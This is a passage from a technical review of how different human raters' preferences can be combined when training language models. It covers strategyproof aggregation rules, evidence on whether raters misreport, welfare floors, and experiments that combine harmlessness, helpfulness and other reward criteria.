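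That lie works however many raters are on the other side, because taking the minimum doesn't dilute any rater's report. Under geometric pooling, by contrast, the lone rater would have to report 0.9995 to get 0.6 against four opponents, and under averaging they could get no more than 0.36.

Their remedy adapts the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory. The rule picks the pool q with the smallest total distance to the raters' reports, and each rater pays for the harm they do to the others:

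payment by rater i = (others' total distance from q) − (smallest total distance the others could have had without i)

Rater i can't affect the second term, so rater i wants to minimise the rest, which is the rater's own distance from q plus everyone else's. The rule already minimises that total if rater i reports honestly.

This works only if the pool really does minimise the chosen distance. As the earlier KL results imply, geometric pooling needs the divergence from pool to raters, not the reverse direction that Park and colleagues pair with it. With the right direction, the fifth rater in the comparison example faces these costs:

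| Fifth rater's report | Pooled probability | Distance from true view | Payment | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (honest) | 0.396 | 1.16 | 0.53 | 1.69 |
| 0.0001 | 0.206 | 0.45 | 1.65 | 2.10 |

The lie brings the pool closer to the rater's view, but the rater loses more by it than they gain. If a developer used geometric pooling with the reverse direction, the fifth rater would do best by lying the opposite way and claiming a milder view than they hold, about 0.115.

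Even the correct version charges dissenters most. The fifth rater pays 0.53 for an honest report, and each of the other four pays 0.03. The scheme also assumes that a unit of distance is worth the same amount of money to everyone. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could collect the charges as taxes, or that companies could deduct them from raters' pay. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

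*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) instead adjusts raters' weights over time so that honest feedback earns more influence or pay in the long run. The developer needs something to check the raters against, so the method suits questions of fact better than questions of taste.

### Voting query by query

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, describe a large family of strategyproof rules for a model that faces many queries, each a choice between two responses. For each query, the developer reduces every rater's report to a vote for one response. The model can then follow any rule under which an extra vote for a response never makes that response less likely, and a unanimous vote always wins. A rater's welfare is the sum of what they get on each query,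 and an honest vote is their best option on each query separately, so no combination of lies can help them.

Majority voting and random dictatorship both belong to this family. Under random dictatorship, the model follows one randomly chosen rater on each query. In the comparison example, majority voting always picks A, and random dictatorship picks it 80% of the time. A single set of model parameters can match random dictatorship's average effect on each rater, or come as close as desired, so a developer doesn't need to store a model of every rater.

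Wojtowicz and colleagues also give a general test, based on earlier work by Barberà and Peleg. A rule is strategyproof exactly when the others' reports determine a menu of outcomes for each rater and the rule gives that rater their favourite from it. In the example about answer length, the other four reports leave the rater who wants 300 words a menu of 100 to 200, and the median gives them 200. Under the mean, the same rater can get any length by choosing the right report, but honestly reporting 300 doesn't get them 300.

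Ordinary pooled training comes close to this family when raters are consistent, meaning that each rater always chooses the response they prefer. Labels then don't show how strongly raters prefer a response, so raters can't exaggerate that strength. Pooled training then has the same average effect on each rater as a random dictatorship, provided that a rater's chance of labelling a query doesn't depend on the query.

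With noisy raters the guarantee fails. A rater can always gain by choosing more consistently than they really would, and exaggerating further always gains a little more. The difference between pooled training and random dictatorship shrinks exponentially as each rater's smallest preference gap grows. The relevant factor is about 0.01 for a gap of 4.6 but 0.54 for a gap of 0.62, so the two methods still differ substantially when raters are nearly indifferent.

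These results assume that the model faces the same mix of queries in use as in training, and that it gives each response with the probability its fitted reward predicts. They need not hold for a policy that always gives the top-scoring response. The raters who falsely ranked B last were perfectly consistent, yet they still benefited because their lie changed which of three responses came first.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can also yield an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total welfare, although they found no such extreme losses in their four datasets. The loss is largest when a few people care a great deal and most people lean slightly the other way. If the rewards in the comparison example are comparable between raters, always answering B gives a total 1.06 higher than a coin flip, and random dictatorship gives a total 0.64 lower than a coin flip.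 In Kleine Buening and colleagues' example, the loss is limited to a factor of k only because every reward is between 0 and 1.

### Do real raters misreport?

The clearest evidence that people exaggerate comes from a laboratory experiment in Puppe and Rollmann (2021), *Mean versus median voting in multi-dimensional budget allocation problems*, where participants voted on how to divide a fixed budget among projects. When the best strategy under the mean rule was easy to see, people voted for extreme allocations, as theory predicts. Results for a rescaled median were more mixed.

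In theory, raters may not always be honest under a median. Rollmann points out in *Voting over Resource Allocation* that the median also has equilibria in which people misreport, some of them worse for everyone. For example, if all five raters ask for a 50-word answer, none of them can change the median alone, even if they would all prefer 200 words.

The argument that labellers lie strategically in RLHF rests mostly on incentives. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe labellers who might misreport to spread their own views, but don't document any who did. A contractor who labels a random sample of prompts has little to gain from lying and probably doesn't know how the developer combines the labels. An organised group taking part in a public consultation on a model's principles has a much stronger motive and can coordinate its votes.

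There is far more evidence of unreliable labels than of dishonest ones. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 20% to 40% of preference pairs in modern datasets may be corrupted or inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often answer without holding any opinion on the question, and find that the resulting inconsistency leans in particular directions instead of cancelling out. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), researchers secretly swapped people's recorded preferences between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. People who miss such a swap are unlikely to be choosing strategically.

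A deliberate campaign could be hard to spot among so many errors. Wu also corrupted labels on purpose and found that the reward signal halved only when between a sixth and a third of them were wrong. Accuracy on pairs of responses, the usual test, barely changed as the corruption increased, so a developer who relied on it could miss substantial tampering.

Methods for filtering out bad labels have trouble distinguishing raters who lie from raters who sincerely disagree. Cao and colleagues' method estimates each rater's reliability and the probability that each label is correct. If the model currently gives A a 0.9 chance of being the better response, and a rater with an estimated reliability of 0.8 picks B, the method gives that label a 31% chance of being correct. Training then treats the label mostly as a vote for A. This is sensible if the rater misclicked or lied, but the method treats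 a sincere rater with unusual tastes the same way.

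## What has happened when models were trained with these rules?

Experiments have not shown any one rule to be best overall. When researchers applied several rules to real people's choices, averaging rewards and averaging probabilities both left some people worse off than a coin flip would have. Guaranteeing each person a minimum level of welfare prevented this but lowered average welfare. Several recent experiments have trained language models with the minimum, or with rules between the minimum and the mean, but they combined criteria such as harmlessness and humour rather than different people's judgments. These experiments are useful evidence about the mathematics, but they don't test whether a rule is fair to people.

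### Real choices in four domains

In 2022, Bakker and colleagues ranked candidate consensus statements by welfare functions ranging from the sum of people's utilities towards the minimum. In 2024, MaxMin-RLHF used the minimum itself, training a language model to do as well as possible for the worst-off group.

Wojtowicz and colleagues compare rules on real people's choices in four domains: who should receive a kidney, where donated food should go, whom to save in a trolley problem, and which of two language-model responses is better. They describe each option by 5 to 20 features and fit a separate Bradley–Terry reward to each person's choices. The language-model data cover 2,387 raters and use 15 features per response.

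The researchers did not train a language model. They calculated from the fitted rewards how each rule would have affected each person. A person's welfare is the average over all queries of

(reward of the first response − reward of the second) × (probability of giving the first − ½)

A coin flip therefore scores zero, and anyone with a negative score would have been better off with one. In the comparison example, which has only one query, the rules affect the five raters like this:

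| Rule | Probability of A | Raters 1 to 4, each | Rater 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher mean reward always wins | 0 | −0.31 | 2.30 | 1.06 |
| Ordinary training | 0.522 | 0.01 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Random dictatorship | 0.80 | 0.19 | −1.38 | −0.64 |
| Highest mean reward with a floor of −0.10 | 0.34 | −0.10 | 0.74 | 0.34 |

With a single contested query, any rule except a coin flip has to harm someone. Over many queries, a rater can lose on some and gain on others, so everyone could in principle gain overall, but this did not happen with the language-model responses. Welfare varied widely between raters, and each of the first three rules in the table left some of them below zero.

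The published comparison for these responses multiplies every fitted preference by 100, which makes people's choices almost perfectly consistent. Ordinary training then behaves almost exactly like random dictatorship, so the comparison is little help in judging how those two rules differ when raters are noisy. Under all three rules, welfare varied more between people as their choices became more consistent.

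The trolley problems and the language-model data are the more informative of the four domains, because people disagreed there about which features were good. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about that and differed in how strongly they felt. When everyone leans towards the same option, all four ways of combining judgments pick it, so the kidney and food data are of little use for comparing the methods. The differences in strength may also just reflect how consistently people answered.

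### What a floor costs

The last row of the table comes from a rule that maximises the mean reward while keeping everyone's welfare at or above a set floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this is the same as maximising a weighted mean in which everyone keeps their original weight and people who would otherwise fall below the floor get extra. In the comparison example, each of the first four raters has to count 1.86 times as much as before, which makes them exactly balance the fifth. The Nash product instead adjusts everyone's weight continuously, including the weights of people far above the fallback.

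A floor of zero is always achievable, because flipping a coin on every query gives everyone exactly zero. The Nash product, measured from the same coin flip, requires a policy that puts everyone strictly above zero, and no such policy exists in the comparison example.

With a very low floor, the developer still maximizes the mean reward. Raising the floor to the highest level that everyone can reach gives the worst-off person the best possible result. If the floor rises in equal steps, each step reduces total welfare by at least as much as the one before.

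In the language-model data, the floor removed all the harm below the chosen level, but the loss in average welfare grew as the floor rose. Most of this loss came from a small number of raters whose floors were binding. Including them lowered welfare for everyone else, which is a familiar problem with vetoes. The calculation protects all of these raters equally, though some may have had unusual tastes and others may have answered so erratically that the fitted reward describes them poorly.

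The floor can avoid part of the problem of comparing people's scales. Doubling all of one person's rewards doubles their welfare but cannot change its sign, so a floor of zero protects the same people as before. Wojtowicz and colleagues also suggest a floor that lets each person lose at most a fixed fraction of the most they could have gained, and rescaling does not affect whom it protects either. However, training still maximises the mean reward, which depends on everyone's scale.

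### Why summing log-sigmoids acts like an "and"

Developers often have several reward models, such as one for harmlessness and one for helpfulness. If they add the two rewards, a very high score on one can make up for a poor score on the other. In 2024, Zihao Wang and colleagues proposed passing each reward through a log-sigmoid before adding them.

Let d be a response's lead on one criterion, meaning its reward minus a reference value such as the reward of an ordinary answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(d) is the probability that the response beats the reference on that criterion. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so with k criteria

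log σ(d₁) + … + log σ(dₖ) = log( σ(d₁) × … × σ(dₖ) )

If the criteria are independent, the product is the probability that the response beats the reference on every one of them, which is why the sum behaves like a logical "and". Two responses with these leads show the effect:

| | Lead on harmlessness | Lead on helpfulness | Sum of leads | Chance of beating the reference on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
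| X | −2 | 4 | 2 | 0.12 |
| Y | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.46 |

X wins if we add the leads, but Y wins if we add their log-sigmoids. Under the second rule, X's overall chance cannot exceed 0.12, its chance on harmlessness alone, however helpful it is. A small improvement in X's harmlessness therefore raises its score 49 times as much as the same improvement in its helpfulness.

The log-sigmoid rule differs from geometric pooling, although both multiply probabilities. Geometric pooling also includes the probabilities of losing to the reference, so it averages the leads and would pick X. The log-sigmoid rule is closer to a Nash product in which each criterion's utility is the probability of beating the reference on that criterion, and the fallback utility is zero.

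The reference value matters in much the same way as a fallback point. If the developer raised it by five points on both criteria, X and Y would both fall far short, and X would win. Far below the reference, log σ(d) is almost equal to d, so setting the reference too high turns the rule back into nearly a plain sum and removes the protection the reference was supposed to provide.

### Language models trained on several criteria

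Xiong and Singh tested a power mean with p = 0.5, halfway between the geometric and arithmetic means. They started from Llama 2 7B and trained separate policies for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, using reward models that other people had built. Their method then combined these policies over seven rounds, adjusting the weights each time. The target was a minimum level for the power mean of the average rewards, and a model's score was its distance from that target, so lower is better. With equal weights on the two criteria, the scores were:

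| Method | Harmless and helpful | Harmless and humorous |
|---|---|---|
| Xiong and Singh's method | 0.015 | 0.720 |
| Multiplying the policies | 0.103 | 0.723 |
| Averaging the policies' parameters | 0.078 | 0.882 |
| Training directly on the power mean | 1.314 | 1.970 |

The second and third methods aim at an ordinary weighted mean, so they naturally end up further from a power-mean target. The table shows that Xiong and Singh's method comes close to its own target, but not that users would prefer the result. With humour, its advantage over multiplying the policies almost disappears.

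The method in the last row aimed for the same power mean but did worst. A power mean needs non-negative rewards, but reward models often produce negative ones, so the researchers replaced those with zero. A response whose harmlessness improved from −3 to −1 then got no credit for it. They suspect that this left training with too little signal. The poor result therefore seems to stem from the lack of a fixed zero point in Bradley–Terry rewards.

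They also compared their method with max-min RLHF, which maximises the lower of the two rewards:

| | Harmlessness | Humour or helpfulness | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless and humorous: Xiong and Singh | 1.097 | 1.297 | 1.097 |
| Harmless and humorous: max-min | 1.530 | 1.146 | 1.146 |
| Harmless and helpful: Xiong and Singh | 0.034 | 0.497 | 0.034 |
| Harmless and helpful: max-min | −0.135 | 0.393 | −0.135 |

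Each method did better on one pair of objectives, although Xiong and Singh describe their own results as better. On harmlessness and humour, max-min RLHF had the higher minimum, sum and product.

Another of their experiments uses two "groups", each of which is a target for the same two rewards rather than a set of human raters. One target requires a power mean of the rewards to be above a certain level, and the other requires both rewards to be above a certain level. Across ten settings, their consensus method came closer to meeting both targets in seven, and a variant of max-min RLHF came closer in three.

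Five of those settings, the harmless-and-helpful experiments, do not really test agreement between groups. The second group requires only that neither reward be negative, and the first group's target already ensures that, so satisfying both groups is the same problem as satisfying the first alone. The method's scores match its single-group scores to within 0.001. In the other five settings, the consensus method won three and the max-min variant won two.

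Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, relax the protection of individual criteria. They argue that training can get stuck at a cautious compromise, where every step forward hurts some criterion even though a result that is better on all of them lies further on. Their method temporarily allows steps that hurt one criterion if they improve the others.

For each word the model produces, the method estimates how much better or worse than expected the word is on each criterion. If the word is worse than expected on one criterion but better on the others by a total of S, the method multiplies the penalty from the first criterion by 2σ(−S/τ), where σ is the logistic function and τ controls how much the penalty shrinks. With τ = 1 and S = 2, this factor is about 0.24. A penalty of 3 then counts as about 0.72, so training encourages a word that a plain sum would discourage. The factor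 doesn't depend on the size of the penalty, so a severe penalty shrinks by the same proportion as a mild one. Tan and colleagues expect this effect to fade as training settles and the available gains become smaller.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B to be helpful and harmless and had another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, grade the answers. Their method scored 5.71 for helpfulness and 9.28 for harmlessness, compared with 5.18 and 8.87 for the best of three other combination methods. None of the three was a product or a minimum, so the result doesn't show whether leniency works better than protection. There were also only two criteria, so neither could form a majority, and either one could outweigh the other. A model about an eighth of the size, trained in the same way, got a slightly higher average grade than the larger one, which suggests that the grades don't reflect some differences in quality.

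### Geometric means of objectives and reasoning steps

Two systems from 2026 use a geometric mean directly. Neither combines people, but both had to deal with scores near zero.

*OneTrans-GSR* (2026), from a team at ByteDance, describes a shopping recommender that chooses a list of items for each user. During training it generates 32 lists per request, and reward models score each one for clicks, orders, sales value and expected repeat purchases. The system rescales the scores for each objective so that the worst of the 32 lists gets 0 and the best gets 1. It then raises any score below 0.0001 to 0.0001 and takes a weighted geometric mean of each list's four scores.

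Suppose the weights are equal and a list is the best of the 32 on three objectives but the worst on the fourth. Its arithmetic mean is 0.75. Its geometric mean is 0.10, below that of a mediocre list that scores 0.3 on every objective. If the floor were 0.01 instead, the lopsided list would score 0.32 and beat the mediocre one, so the choice of floor can decide the ranking even though it looks like a technical safeguard.

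The rescaling matters just as much. The worst list on an objective gets the floor score even if it scores only slightly below the best, and whether a list is worst depends on the other 31. Using each rater's lowest-rated response as the fallback in a Nash product has the same weakness. If all 32 lists tie on an objective, they all get the floor score and that objective doesn't affect the ranking.

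The geometric mean had the largest average gains of four training methods in predicted orders (31%) and predicted sales value (29%) over the lists the existing system had shown. Another method, which rescales each objective separately before combining them, gained more on clicks (15% against 8%). The team concludes that no method was best on everything and that the day-to-day variation is too large to rank them with confidence.

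These gains are also only reward-model scores, and in a live test of two versions of the system, the version with the higher scores raised actual sales less. Training with a single reward model raised predicted sales value by 34% and actual sales per user by 1.4%. Training with three reward models and a penalty for disagreement between them raised predicted sales value by 29% and actual sales per user by 2.6%. The experiments on harmlessness, helpfulness and humour rely heavily on reward-model scores, so their rankings could be misleading in the same way. The live test compared the whole system with its predecessor, so the extra sales can't be attributed to the geometric mean alone.

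In *Grounding the Score*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) use geometric means to check solutions to maths problems that include pictures. Each solution includes a list of facts read from the picture, and a separate model scores how well the picture supports each one. The geometric mean of these scores, with a tiny constant added to avoid zeros, measures how reliable the reading is.

If four claims have support of 0.9 and the fifth has none, the geometric mean gives a reliability of 0.06, compared with an arithmetic mean of 0.72. The system then discards about 99% of its own reward for every step that depends on the picture. If the fifth claim is too vague to check, the system gives it 0.5 instead of 0, and reliability is 0.80. A developer pooling raters' judgments with a geometric mean would face the same choice between "unsupported" and "unknown" whenever a rater skipped a question.

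They also used a geometric mean to combine the scores of a solution's steps, and compared it with four alternatives for picking the best of eight solutions. The solutions came from three sizes of the model InternVL2.5, and the table covers the two smaller sizes.

| How the steps are combined | Accuracy, 8B model | Accuracy, 26B model |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of scores | 41.7% | 46.8% |
| Position of the first error | 41.3% | 46.3% |
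| Share of steps judged correct | 41.0% | 45.8% |
| Length of runs of correct steps | 40.7% | 45.4% |
| Weighted arithmetic mean of scores | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| *One solution, no selection* | *32.8%* | *37.2%* |

Choosing among eight solutions helped far more than changing the rule. Of the alternatives, the weighted mean is closest to an ordinary arithmetic mean, but it counts later steps more heavily, so the weights could explain its poor result. Without results for a plain arithmetic mean of the same scores, the size of the geometric mean's advantage is unclear.

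Multiplying scores makes sense for reasoning steps, because one false step can ruin a proof however good the others are. The same argument applies to a response that has to be both harmless and helpful. It doesn't apply to raters, because an answer that one rater dislikes can still serve the others well.

### Comparisons still missing

None of these experiments compares all four rules by training otherwise identical language models on the same real raters' judgments. Wojtowicz and colleagues use real people, but they don't train a language model or test the Nash product. Xiong and Singh train language models, as do Tan and colleagues, but both papers combine criteria rather than different raters' judgments.

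Some of the other evidence comes from simulated raters, as in Shirali and colleagues' test on Llama-3-8B and Aouad and colleagues' test of the sign estimator. Simulated raters are useful because the researcher knows their true rewards and can check whether a method recovers the mean. But they have steady preferences and follow the assumed choice model, and real raters often do neither.

Anthropic chose the principles for its collective constitution by multiplying agreement rates across real groups of people. But the comparison model wasn't trained on principles chosen from the same votes by overall agreement, so the comparison can't separate the effect of multiplying from the effect of asking the public.

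Linear and geometric pooling would not be hard to test directly. In Park and colleagues' training procedure, raters state probabilities for a pair of answers, a pooling rule combines them, and the computer draws the winning label from the pooled result. DPO then trains on those labels as usual. A developer could compare the two rules by changing only the pooling step. Adding the Nash product would require scores for each answer and for a fallback such as a refusal.

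Judging the resulting models is harder, because the choice of measure can favour one pooling rule. Testing how well a model predicts a random rater's next choice favours linear pooling by construction, and scoring by mean reward favours geometric pooling. A fairer test would ask the same raters again to compare each model's answers with a refusal, and would report the results for the worst-served raters as well as the average.
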